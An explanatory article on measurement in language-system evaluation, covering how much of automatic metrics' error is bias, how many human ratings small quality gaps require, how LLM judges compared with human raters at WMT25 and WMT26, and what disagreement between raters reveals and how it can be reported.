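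Consider a case in which the panel is wrong about a pair 10% of the time and the metric departs from its settled answer 5% of the time. If the settled answer is right, the metric's observed error is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0 + 0.05, or 0.14. If the settled answer is wrong, the observed error is −0.9 × 0.10 + 1 − 0.05, or 0.86. In the second case, both kinds of random error lower the observed error, because they occasionally bring the metric into agreement with the panel. The bias term is the 0 in the first sum and the 1 in the second. Its average over many pairs is the share of pairs the metric would get wrong however many outputs it scored.

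### What Wei and Jia measured

Wei and Jia used WMT raters' scores for 261 systems that translated into English between 2016 and 2019. Each system had roughly 1,300 to 5,600 ratings, and comparing systems within each year and language gave 1,324 pairs. For summarisation they used SummEval, in which three experts scored 100 summaries from each of 17 systems, giving 136 pairs. They simulated repeat studies with the bootstrap, drawing new samples at random from the existing data 10,000 times.

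| Task | Metric | Observed error | From noise | From bias | From variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | BERTScore | 0.102 | 0.003 | 0.086 | 0.013 |
| Translation | chrF | 0.124 | 0.010 | 0.105 | 0.009 |
| Translation | BLEU | 0.141 | 0.008 | 0.127 | 0.007 |
| Summarisation | ROUGE | 0.296 | −0.006 | 0.294 | 0.008 |
| Summarisation | BERTScore | 0.330 | −0.004 | 0.338 | −0.004 |

Nearly all of each metric's error is bias. BERTScore would end up scoring the wrong system higher in about 114 of the 1,324 translation pairs, and ROUGE would do so in 40 of the 136 summarisation pairs. The panels were also far from perfect, since two full-size panels disagreed on about 6.5% of the translation pairs in the simulation.

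Wei and Jia then worked out how small a human study would have to be before it erred as often as the metric. For BERTScore in translation, the break-even point was about 600 ratings per system, so a team that could afford only 200 would have done better with the metric. ROUGE did much worse in summarisation. If the true gap in the worked example were 5 points instead of 1, a study with just 15 ratings per system would err as often as ROUGE, 29% of the time.

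These metrics are old, and their error rates are now mainly of historical interest. The method can also misjudge any metric, because the bootstrap treats the full set of collected ratings as correct. If those ratings happened to put the wrong system ahead, a metric that picked the right one would appear biased. This is most likely when the two systems are close. The figure of 600 is an average over easy and difficult comparisons, so BERTScore may be worth many more or many fewer ratings in a particular comparison.

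### How many ratings a small gap needs

Ratings vary because raters disagree about the same translation and because some of a system's translations are better than others. Better raters can remove only the first source of variation. Wei and Jia therefore imagined a "perfect annotator" who gives each translation the average score that infinitely many ordinary raters would give it. BERTScore matched 300 judgements per system from this annotator or 600 from ordinary raters, so roughly half the variance of a single rating came from disagreement or inattention.

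Even the perfect annotator needed at least 10,000 judgements to detect a 1-point gap reliably. The usual formula for the number of ratings per system shows why:

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (1.96 + 1.645)^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\delta$ the true gap. The constants are set for a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists and a 5% chance of missing a real one. With the perfect annotator's $\sigma$ of 19.27 (the paper calls this a variance, but the result follows only if it is a standard deviation), detecting a 1-point gap takes about 9,650 judgements per system. Because the gap is squared in the formula, a 3-point gap takes about 1,070 and a half-point gap about 38,600. The five best Chinese-to-English systems at WMT in 2019 were within 3 points of one another.

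Evaluators can reduce these numbers by having both systems translate the same sentences, then analysing the difference in scores sentence by sentence. The formula assumes that the two systems' scores are independent, but a hard sentence tends to lower both, and subtracting one score from the other removes this shared effect. If the scores correlate at 0.5, the evaluator needs half as many ratings. In the worked example, this correlation would reduce the standard error from 1.44 to 1.02 and the chance of naming the wrong system from 24% to 16%. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found that this paired design was generally more efficient on WMT data. WMT used it in 2024 and 2025, after several years of comparing systems on separate samples.

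Wei and Jia also claim that metrics have an advantage when systems are close in quality. Part of their evidence is that BERTScore showed a statistically significant difference in more than half of the pairs where the raters did not. But a significant difference doesn't establish that the metric favoured the better system, because a metric with an expected gap of −0.5 would also show one, in favour of the worse system.

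Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, estimated how large a metric lead must be to predict a significant difference by the metric's own scores and by human ratings. A lead of 0.87 BLEU points gave 80% confidence that the difference would be significant by BLEU's own scores. A lead of 3.0 points gave the same confidence that human ratings would show a significant difference in the same direction. For GPT-4.1 used as an LLM judge, the two figures were 1.5 and 6.1 points. Some leads between the two thresholds are real but have too few human ratings to confirm them, while others come from the metric's bias, and the thresholds alone can't distinguish them.

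### Whether the raters are unbiased

In this argument, the truth is defined as the raters' own long-run average, so the raters are unbiased by definition. If the construct is instead the quality that readers experience, or accuracy as an expert would judge it, raters can be biased just as a metric can. Suppose the raters in the worked example share a preference for B's smoother style that raises B's ratings by 1.5 points. Their expected gap is then −0.5 instead of 1. With 600 ratings per system, they rate the wrong system higher 64% of the time, and with 10,000, 92% of the time.

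Wei and Jia acknowledge this. The WMT raters were a mix of crowdworkers and researchers. WMT asked them how well a translation expressed the meaning of the reference text, so a mistake in the reference could make the rating wrong. In an earlier year, WMT asked about grammar and adequacy separately, and the systems ranked differently on the two questions. Freitag and colleagues had also found that metrics could agree with professional linguists better than crowdworkers did.

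In WMT's 2020 evaluation, the first round of human ratings disagreed with most metrics about which of two systems was better, and a second round agreed with the metrics. Wei and Jia attribute this to the high variance of human ratings, but a bias among the first raters would have produced the same result.

More recent evidence suggests that ordinary raters miss many errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled professional translators marked errors in translations that WMT's annotators had already marked. The professionals marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators had found, but WMT's annotators had marked only 21% of the errors that the professionals found. A separate group of annotators, using WMT's method, marked 52% of these. Two automatic systems, one based on GPT-4o, also did better than WMT's annotators, marking 33–44%. However, these percentages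 don't account for false alarms, so a system that marks too much can look better than it is.

If annotators overlook the same proportion of errors in every system's output, the measured gap between systems shrinks and becomes harder to detect, but their order stays the same. The order can change if one system's errors are easier to overlook, for example because its mistranslations are fluent. So the 21% figure is a good reason to doubt that the raters are unbiased, but it doesn't show which comparisons came out wrong.

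### Human raters ranked alongside metrics

Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested newer metrics and human raters in the same way. They used seven test sets from 2020 to 2024 in which different people had scored the same translations. The standard was a set of human scores from MQM, a method in which experienced annotators mark errors. They ranked each of the other sets of human scores as if it were another metric. No rater contributed to both the standard and a set being ranked, because that would have inflated the agreement between the two.

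Soft pairwise accuracy measured how well each evaluator ranked the systems. It compares the confidence that one system beats another under the evaluator's scores with the confidence under the standard's scores. If the p-value for a pair is 0.02 under the standard and 0.30 under the metric, the metric scores 1 − 0.28, or 0.72, for that pair. The final score is the average over all pairs.

Human entries that used MQM consistently ranked at the top only in the 2020 data. For English-to-German translation in 2022, the metric MetricX-23-QE scored 94.9% at the system level, and two human entries scored 94.5% and 92.6%. The differences among the three were not significant. For English-to-Spanish translation in 2024, two automatic metrics scored about 86%, and the only human entry, which used a simpler form of error marking, scored 80%.

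At the item level, Proietti and colleagues counted how often an evaluator ranked two translations of the same text in the same order as the standard, with allowance for ties. In the 2022 German data, one set of human ratings came first with 61.1%, while another came below several metrics with 55.6%. Both sets used the same method, so a team that could afford only one would not have known whether its raters were better or worse than a metric.

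That result supports Wei and Jia's argument, since a single set of ratings is roughly what most evaluators can pay for. It doesn't show that metrics have overtaken human judgement in general. Proietti and colleagues consider a claim of human parity premature, and some of their reasons are strong. In the 2024 Spanish data, a control metric that uses only the translation, and so measures little except fluency, did as well as the human entry at the system level, possibly because the translations differed mainly in small points of style. In the 2023 German data, most of the human entries were in the same statistical group as BLEU, which suggests poor annotation or too little data, since only 145 segments (sentences or paragraphs) were usable. A metric may also score higher because it reproduces the habits of the particular raters who supplied the standard.

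The item-level results also depend on the statistic. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, Dilanni and Deutsch (2025) object that counting correctly ordered pairs gives a trivial difference the same weight as a serious one. Their alternative, pairwise difference Pearson, takes the difference between two systems' scores on the same text and correlates the metric's differences with the raters'. With this statistic, two repeat sets of human ratings rose from fifth and eighth place to first and second on the 2023 English-to-German data.

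This can't settle whether people are better, because Dilanni and Deutsch assume that they are and treat a high rank for human ratings as a sign of a good statistic. They do have independent evidence for their statistic, though. On the 2024 German data, the fluency-only control fell from sixth place to sixteenth. The statistic also agreed much more closely with how serious annotators considered different kinds of error, with a rank correlation of 0.74 against 0.30.

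### LLM judges at WMT25 and WMT26

Lavie and colleagues ran the 2025 evaluation on 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems in each. The organisers chose difficult texts and longer passages than in earlier years. The table shows agreement with human ratings, averaged over the 14 language pairs that had reference texts.

| Method | Kind | System level | Item level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
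| TASER-Ref | LLM judge using OpenAI's o3 | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Embedding comparison | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Shared character strings | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Shared word strings | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on human scores | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET-22 | Trained on human scores | 0.709 | 0.539 |

LLM judges were best at ranking systems, while older metrics that compare an output with a reference text did better on single outputs. The organisers were surprised by the older metrics' strong results and could not fully explain them. When they tried a simpler statistic at the system level, the ranking of the metrics hardly changed.

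The organisers found one reason why the trained metrics did poorly. Some developers had tuned their translation systems to score well on such metrics, which can give those systems an undeserved lead. When the organisers kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's agreement with the raters rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while that of GPT-4.1 and BLEU each changed by less than 0.01. In Wei and Jia's terms, the tuning had increased COMET-22's bias, and scoring more outputs would not have reduced it. The older metrics depended heavily on the quality of the reference texts. YiSi-1's system-level agreement was 0.163 lower for languages with poor references than for those with good ones.

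In the 2025 results, human raters were also much more reliable than metrics at catching translations in the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters where the task required Cyrillic. Lavie and colleagues tested how well other evaluators could identify translations that one annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. They used the F1 score, which is lowered by both missed failures and false alarms. A second human annotator reached 86% for Serbian and 78% for Bhojpuri, against 74% and 67% for the best automatic method in each language. For Egyptian Arabic, the annotator reached 98% and the best metrics 84%, but a control that had no access to the translation reached 76%, so access to it added only 8 points. In Icelandic and Russian, where wrong scripts and dialects were not the main problem, the best LLM judge did slightly better than the second annotator.

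At WMT26, in October 2026, LLM judges led at both the system level and the item level. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's Hunyuan team on its translation models, reproduces the scores for eight translation directions. At the system level, a judge based on Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.924 and one based on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.920, compared with 0.890 for chrF and 0.862 for COMET-22. At the item level, the two judges scored 0.736 and 0.735, compared with 0.601 for chrF and 0.610 for COMET-22. But a judge based on the older Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.510 at the item level, below chrF.

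Better models probably explain part of the change from 2025, but the item-level figures for the two years are not comparable. WMT26 used Dilanni and Deutsch's correlation instead of the share of correctly ordered pairs. The old statistic favours methods that give finely graded scores, which may explain some of the LLM judges' poor item-level results in 2025. The published averages also cover a different set of languages, and WMT (2026) planned a new "contrastive" version of error marking for its human annotators.

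The Hunyuan team also compared its LLM judge, TransRubric, with ten professional annotators who had majored in English. Each annotator scored 651 translations between Chinese and English, three for each source text. English translation experts then revised the scores, and the average of the revised scores became the standard. TransRubric preferred the same translation as the standard in 59.9% of pairs, more often than seven of the ten annotators, whose average was 54.7%. The standard was built from the annotators' own scores, which should have helped them. One annotator's opinion was therefore weak evidence of which translation in a pair was better, and the judge's was somewhat stronger. The comparison did not include a panel of annotators, the obvious alternative for anyone who can pay for it.

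Some developers have already switched from trained metrics to LLM judges. The AI company Cohere, for example, uses GPT-5.6 Sol to score its translation model. *North Small Translate* (2026) cites the WMT25 results and Cohere's internal tests as evidence that trained metrics no longer track human ratings well. Using an LLM judge is reasonable for comparing whole systems, but the WMT25 results would not have justified using one to identify individual bad translations.

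### What the ratings cost

Wei and Jia don't give a price per judgement, since it depends on who the raters are and what they have to do. If each rating takes one minute, collecting 10,000 ratings for each of two systems to detect a 1-point gap takes 333 hours. Detecting a half-point gap takes four times as long, or 1,333 hours. *PEAR* (Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post, 2026) describes human evaluation as the highest-quality signal, but hard to extend to the growing number of systems, subjects and languages.

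BLEU and chrF cost almost nothing to run. LLM judges cost more, especially those that reason at length before giving a score, and the total rises with every output. Developers are working to reduce this cost. For example, *Pterodactyl* (2026) describes a WMT26 entry designed as an "ultra-low-cost" way to separate translations with errors from those without.

However, scoring more outputs with the same metric is cheap but adds little accuracy. In Wei and Jia's translation data, removing the noise in the human labels and scoring unlimited outputs would have lowered the metrics' observed error by only one or two percentage points. Once a metric has scored a normal test set, the remaining budget is better spent on human ratings, which evaluators can use to check whether the metric is biased towards the worse system. Gao and colleagues use human ratings to correct a metric's bias.

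## The case that disagreement between raters is information

Wei and Jia treat disagreement between raters as noise, which an evaluator can reduce by buying more ratings or avoid by using a steadier metric. Other researchers think much of it is worth measuring. Raters differ in what they know and want, they can reasonably interpret the same instructions differently, and people have no single standard for qualities such as tact. On this view, an evaluator who keeps only the average loses information about the raters.

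Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between the labels people give, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that only one side can be right. In one of Plank's examples, someone asks "Everything ok?" and gets the reply "I'm just mad at my agent." Careful readers could take that as a yes or a no, but a majority vote would record one answer as the truth and the other as a mistake.

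Panels of raters are often divided. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 descriptions of code changes, written by programmers and scored by six raters from 0 to 4 on two criteria. On each criterion, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least two points for 45–50% of the descriptions.

### Two answers with the same average

Suppose a company is testing an assistant for a spreadsheet program, and a user wants to add up the March expenses. One answer gives the correct steps but surrounds them with general advice, and all four raters give it 3. Another answer is a one-line formula with no explanation. Two raters who have never written a formula give it 1, and two who write them every day give it 5.

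Both answers average 3, but the product team should treat them differently. Cutting the general advice from the first would probably help everyone. Rewriting the second for beginners might annoy the people who liked it, so the team would do better to keep the formula and add an explanation below it, or have the assistant ask how much the user knows. If users quit the product after an answer they would rate 1, the second answer would drive away half of them and the first none.

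Reliability coefficients count this kind of division as error. The earlier formula for a score can be split further to show why:

$$X = T + D + E$$

Here $T$ is the average that all possible raters would give the output, $D$ is one rater's lasting departure from that average, and $E$ is whatever would change if the same rater scored the output again. If the three parts are unrelated, the correlation between two raters and the correlation between one rater's first and second scores are

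$$r_{\text{between}} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(D)+\operatorname{Var}(E)} \qquad r_{\text{within}} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(D)}{\operatorname{Var}(T)+\operatorname{Var}(D)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

If every answer in a test divided readers as evenly as the formula did, $T$ would be 3 for all of them. Reliability between raters would then be zero, even if each rater could repeat every score exactly.

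Whether $D$ is noise depends on the decision. An evaluator who only wants to know which system has the higher average can treat $D$ and $E$ alike, since adding raters reduces both. $D$ is useful when the developer can give different readers different answers, or when a very bad experience for some readers matters more than a very good one for others.

### A hundred opinions per question

Four raters can't reliably show how readers divide. If half of all readers would give the spreadsheet formula a 1 and the other half a 5, a random panel of four would be unanimous one time in eight. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each question to see the division properly. In natural language inference, a rater reads a short context and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct,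 definitely incorrect or neither. Checking whether a source supports a sentence in a summary is much the same task.

The team took 3,113 questions from two well-known collections, choosing those on which only three of the original five raters had agreed, and had them rated again. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of these low-agreement questions from one collection and 32% from the other. The changes amounted to about 4% and 5% of the full sets from which the team drew the questions.

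When five raters split three to two, the split can come from an even division of opinion or from a near-consensus for the minority's answer. Two questions show this. In one, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and raters judged the statement that the person is falling to safety. In the other, a woman on a bench is wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. The original five raters split three to two on both, with the majority choosing "correct". The hundred new raters split 50–50 between "correct" and "neither" on the parachute question, but 93 of them chose "neither" on the headphones question.

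Scoring a model against the majority label makes little sense for the parachute question, because half the crowd would be wrong by that standard. The language models of 2020 were almost perfect on questions with high agreement and barely better than guessing on those with low agreement. Nie and colleagues concluded that improving accuracy on the low-agreement questions might not mean much, and that researchers should compare a model with the whole distribution of human answers.

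### Forcing one answer or accepting several

A single rater may also find more than one answer reasonable. A comment can be toxic under one reading of the instructions and harmless under another, but some forms accept only one answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this restriction affects the choice of an LLM judge. It compares forced choice with response sets, in which a rater marks every answer that could reasonably apply.

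The table shows how the two formats can favour different judges. The first row is adapted from the paper's illustration, and the two judges are invented. Each judge's percentages come from running it many times on the same comment.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are reasonable | Says "toxic" under forced choice | Includes "toxic" in the response set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
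| People | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Judge A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| Judge B | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

When both answers seem reasonable, people choose "toxic" half the time and Judge A always chooses "not toxic". Judge A therefore looks worse than Judge B under forced choice, although it judges the comment exactly as the people do. If a website removed any comment that at least half of its raters could reasonably call toxic, Judge A would remove this one, as the people would, and Judge B would leave it up.

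Collecting more forced-choice ratings would not be enough to show which answers raters consider reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that many different sets of opinions can produce the same ratings unless the form has an option for every combination of reasonable answers. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding "maybe" and telling raters to use it when both answers are reasonable.

They then tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, which covered properties such as relevance, fluency, factual consistency and toxicity. Choosing a judge by its agreement with forced-choice ratings gave results up to 31% worse than choosing by response sets. In the toxicity results from an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight judges, Mistral Small best matched people's decisions about what to remove but ranked seventh under forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced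 choice but was 30% worse than Mistral Small at matching those decisions.

The size of the effect is uncertain, partly because these models are now old. The datasets also contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to model the human response sets. To do this, they needed to know how often a rater who gave the negative answer, such as "not fluent", would also have accepted the positive one. They estimated this rate for the LLM judges by asking the same questions in both forced-choice and response-set formats, and for fluency it ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. They then tried values from the judges' range for the people. The paper also defines a good judge as one whose response sets lead to the same decisions as people's, and this definition favors a measure based on response sets.

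People may have fewer mixed opinions than the higher values imply. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters could choose several labels for each question but chose just one in 83% of their responses, so most of the variation was between people. If the same is true of toxicity or helpfulness, the best forced-choice measure would often do nearly as well as response sets. In the experiments by Guerdan and colleagues, the gap between the two was small until the key quantity reached about 0.2 to 0.3. An evaluator can check this with a small sample, since having people rate about 100 items in both formats recovered most of the benefit.

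### Telling variation from carelessness

Anyone could defend a badly run study by calling its disagreement informative. But some disagreement comes from careless raters, or from instructions so vague that raters answer different questions. Nie and colleagues turned away 40% of the crowdworkers who applied for their main inference task because they failed a test of five easy questions, and later blocked another 14% for mistakes on questions with known answers. Disagreement among raters who have passed such checks is better evidence that judgments vary, though these raters can still make mistakes on particular questions.

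The most direct test for carelessness is to ask the same rater twice. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found that few researchers report how well raters agree with themselves, and argues that they should report this as well as agreement between raters. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), raters scored photographs of events and rescored some of the photographs five months later. Raters' new scores correlated with their own earlier ones at 0.788, while different raters' scores correlated at about 0.67. By the formulas above, about 67% of the variance was common to all raters, 12% came from lasting differences between them, and 21% came from changes within each rater. So roughly a third of the apparent disagreement was stable. This breakdown is approximate because the study used rank correlations.

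Preferences between two chatbot answers can be much less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. Two people with identical tastes would agree no more often than that, so 68% agreement across a panel would not be evidence that its members had different tastes. When the first preference was slight, people chose the same answer in only 17 of 29 cases, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. The researchers then tested models using only the strong preferences.

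*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports the opposite pattern among raters who judged how similar pairs of model responses were. Each rater's scores were stable when they saw the same pairs again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order. But raters often disagreed with one another about similarity of meaning, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.329, compared with 0.606 for similarity of form. Carelessness can't easily explain both the stable scores and the disagreement. The raters probably had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning, although two raters were within one point of each other on a five-point scale in 81.5% of comparisons.

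A stable difference can still be a mistake, because someone who has misread the instructions will probably misread them again. Asking raters for their reasons can expose such mistakes. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), raters explained their labels for inference questions, then checked whether their own labels and reasons made sense, and finally checked one another's. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the first check and to 0.69 after the second, so a good deal of the original variation was error by the raters' own standards. The second increase is harder to interpret, because overruling a minority may remove legitimate readings along with mistakes. Of 153 "neither" labels in the analysis, 92 were rejected only by the other raters.

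Raters' explanations also show where their labels are misleading about how much they agree. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2026) found raters who chose different labels but gave similar explanations. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of its data, raters gave the same label but had understood the text differently.

If vague instructions cause disagreement, clearer ones should raise agreement. The photograph study used two versions of its task and got correlations between raters of 0.676 and 0.631, so disagreement did not depend much on the version. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), in which raters scored how subjective texts were, did report a rise in agreement, from a very low level in the first round. When two of the raters scored 250 of the texts again, their scores correlated with each other at 0.678, but with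 their own earlier scores at only 0.579 and 0.419. If the raters had lasting differences in outlook, their new scores would have matched their own earlier scores more closely than each other's, so the two had probably come to share a way of using the scale. Part of the rise may be a statistical effect, since some of the texts had first-round differences of more than 50 points, and extreme differences tend to shrink when measured again.

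Finally, an evaluator can check whether disagreement is related to some characteristic of the raters, such as their expertise or first language. Plank cites several studies that connect people's labels with their demographic and cultural backgrounds. For the spreadsheet formula, both low scores came from beginners, but with two beginners and two experienced users, chance would produce a perfect split between the groups one time in three. The company would need more beginners and more experienced users, because two of the original four might have unusual tastes, and more answers from the same people would not help much with that.

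When two groups of raters differ widely, one group may be wrong. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, WMT's annotators missed most of the errors that professional translators marked, but the professionals missed few that the annotators marked. If the groups had differed only in their standards, each would probably have missed many of the other's errors.

### Reporting the spread

Plank asks researchers to release every rater's labels, even if only for part of the data, along with information about the raters. For a five-point scale, a report can give the share of ratings at each point next to the average. This requires no new ratings, but shares pooled across all of a system's answers may not show whether raters disagreed. One system might get a 1 from every rater on half its answers and a 5 from every rater on the other half, while another system gets equal numbers of 1s and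 5s on every answer. The pooled shares would be identical. Comparing two raters' scores on each answer would easily distinguish the systems, because the raters would always agree on the first system's answers and would disagree on about half of the second's.

Measuring how much readers disagree about a single answer costs more, because it takes many raters. If half of all readers dislike the answer, the standard error of the measured share is 25 percentage points with four raters, 10 with 25 and 5 with 100. Few evaluators can pay for 100 raters per answer, so it would be useful if LLM judges could predict the disagreement.

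### Whether LLM judges reproduce it

An LLM judge can use the rating scale differently from people across a whole set of outputs. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared scores for the summaries in SummEval. For relevance, 22% of people's scores were 5, 44% were 4 and 27% were 3, while one Mistral model gave a 5 in 95% of cases. For fluency, Gemini Flash gave a 5 in 1% of cases, against 88% for people. Showing it four scored examples raised its figure to 68%. Examples can therefore correct a judge's use of the scale, but a judge with the right overall mix of scores may still fail to identify which summaries people disagree about.

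Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested how well language models predict disagreement between human raters. Using texts that several people had labelled for hate speech, emotion or the helpfulness of chatbot answers, they measured how well models could identify the contested texts and how closely they could predict the share of people giving each label. Asking a model directly for the share worked better than asking it for a label ten times and counting the answers. The direct method did better in 95% of the comparisons on identifying contested texts, and in 98% of those on predicting shares for the most contested ones. The variation in a model's repeated judgements is therefore a poor substitute for a measure of how much people disagree.

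Models trained to reason on problems with a single checkable answer beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons on the most contested texts, but they predicted shares slightly better on a random sample of texts. Reasoning step by step helped the ordinary models in about 70% of comparisons. Showing the models five examples usually helped with hate speech but made the predicted shares for chatbot helpfulness worse every time.

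That study used models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3 generation, but newer models can also detect which texts are contested. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models and found that they disagreed with one another much more on texts that had divided people. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), whose models included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, found that models were less certain about questions on which human annotators agreed less. Neither result means that models score contested texts better than people do, and He and colleagues show that an apparent advantage on such texts can come from how researchers pool the ratings and select the texts.

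Predicting how people will divide is harder, as *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) found. Combining different models helps to some extent. *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation* (2026) found that a group of models could produce proportions of labels similar to people's, but that the models had their own patterns of disagreement. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied 42 LLM judges on texts in eight languages. On subjective criteria, combining judges moved the scores closer to the judges' shared view, which differed from people's. Disagreement among models can therefore help an evaluator decide which outputs need more human raters, but it can't replace those raters' scores.

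## What agreement with human raters shows, and which raters

A metric that correlates highly with one panel's ratings of a set of outputs can predict how that panel would rate those outputs. Whether it also measures quality depends on the panel, and two panels can lead to opposite conclusions about the same metric.

### Professional translators and WMT's raters

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators re-examine part of WMT's 2020 competition. For each of two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English, they took ten translations of the whole test set. People had written three of the German ones and two of the English ones, and machines had produced the rest. Three professionals worked on each segment with the full document in view. They used the MQM method of error marking, with at most five errors per segment and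 these weights:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Segment too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Major, such as a mistranslation | 5 |
| Minor, such as an awkward phrase | 1 |
| Minor punctuation fault | 0.1 |
| Neutral, a matter of taste | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of its error weights, averaged over the translators, so a lower score is better. One mistranslation, two awkward phrases and a misplaced quotation mark add up to 7.1. A punctuation error that changes the meaning, such as leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma", counts as major.

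Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced a stable ranking with clear differences between systems. That is mostly an argument from reliability, and it doesn't show that readers find a mistranslation five times as bad as an awkward phrase. The exact weight probably matters little for ranking, since counting only the major errors gave almost the same order.

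The professionals ranked the translations very differently from WMT's raters. WMT's raters had placed the three human translations into German first, fourth and tenth out of ten. The professionals placed them first, second and third, with 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41 error points per segment, against 2.02 for the best machine. The translation that WMT's raters put last was made by linguists who had reworded an existing translation as much as they could. For Chinese to English, WMT's raters scored only one of the two human translations and put it last of nine. The professionals put both well ahead of every machine.

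The raters may not fully explain the difference, because WMT also used a different method. Its crowdworkers for Chinese to English compared each output with a reference text instead of the Chinese source. For German, WMT used a mix of researchers and translators. To separate the effect of the raters from that of the method, Freitag and colleagues also gave crowdworkers and professionals the same seven-point scale. The crowdworkers ranked the free German translation fifth and one of the human translations into English seventh, while the professionals again ranked all the human translations highest. So the choice of raters mattered even when the scale was the same, although the professionals gave three ratings per segment and the crowdworkers only one.

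A good reason to prefer the professionals' marks is that each one is a specific claim that another translator can check against the original. The professionals differed in strictness, and some gave average scores that differed from the group's by 20–30%. But each marked all ten translations of a document, so a strict translator added error points to every system.

The new ratings also changed how good the metrics looked. The team compared rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The metrics entered in that year's competition had an average tau of 0.64 with the professionals for German and 0.44 for Chinese to English. Going by the published scores, WMT's own ratings of the same machine systems had a tau of only 0.33 and 0.29 with the professionals. Anyone validating the metrics against WMT's ratings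 would have counted many disagreements as the metrics' mistakes when WMT's raters were further from the professionals than the metrics were.

The choice of panel affected which kind of metric agreed better with human ratings. For Chinese to English, simple metrics such as BLEU and chrF had an average tau of 0.51 with WMT's ratings, compared with 0.31 for all metrics. With the professionals' ratings, the simple metrics averaged 0.34, compared with 0.44 for all metrics. WMT's crowdworkers compared outputs with a reference text, as BLEU does, and this shared method may explain the agreement. These figures are rough because they are based on only eight machine systems.

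The metrics worked only for comparing machine systems. When the team added human translations to the systems being ranked, the average tau with the professionals fell from 0.64 to 0.12 for German and from 0.44 to 0.16 for Chinese to English. The largest difference in quality that the professionals found was between human and machine translations, and the metrics' rankings did not reflect it.

### Two panels for the same summaries

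SummEval, which many researchers use to validate metrics for summaries, also has two panels. Three experts and five crowdworkers scored the same 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The summaries came from 16 systems (17 in the version Wei and Jia used), each summarising the same 100 news articles. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had one LLM judge, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, score all the summaries. The table shows how the judge's scores correlated with each panel's average, and how well people predicted the crowdworkers' scores.

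| Criterion | Judge and experts | Judge and crowdworkers | Experts and crowdworkers | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

The judge looks fairly good or useless depending on which panel its scores are compared with. A weakness in the judge can't explain its low correlations with the crowdworkers, because the experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better. Making the judge more capable didn't raise those correlations either. From the smallest version of Qwen2.5 to the largest, the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05.

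Each crowdworker's ratings predicted those of the other four well, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. Their average rating had a reliability of 0.82 to 0.83, compared with 0.71 to 0.96 for the experts' average. Both panels are reliable by the usual standards.

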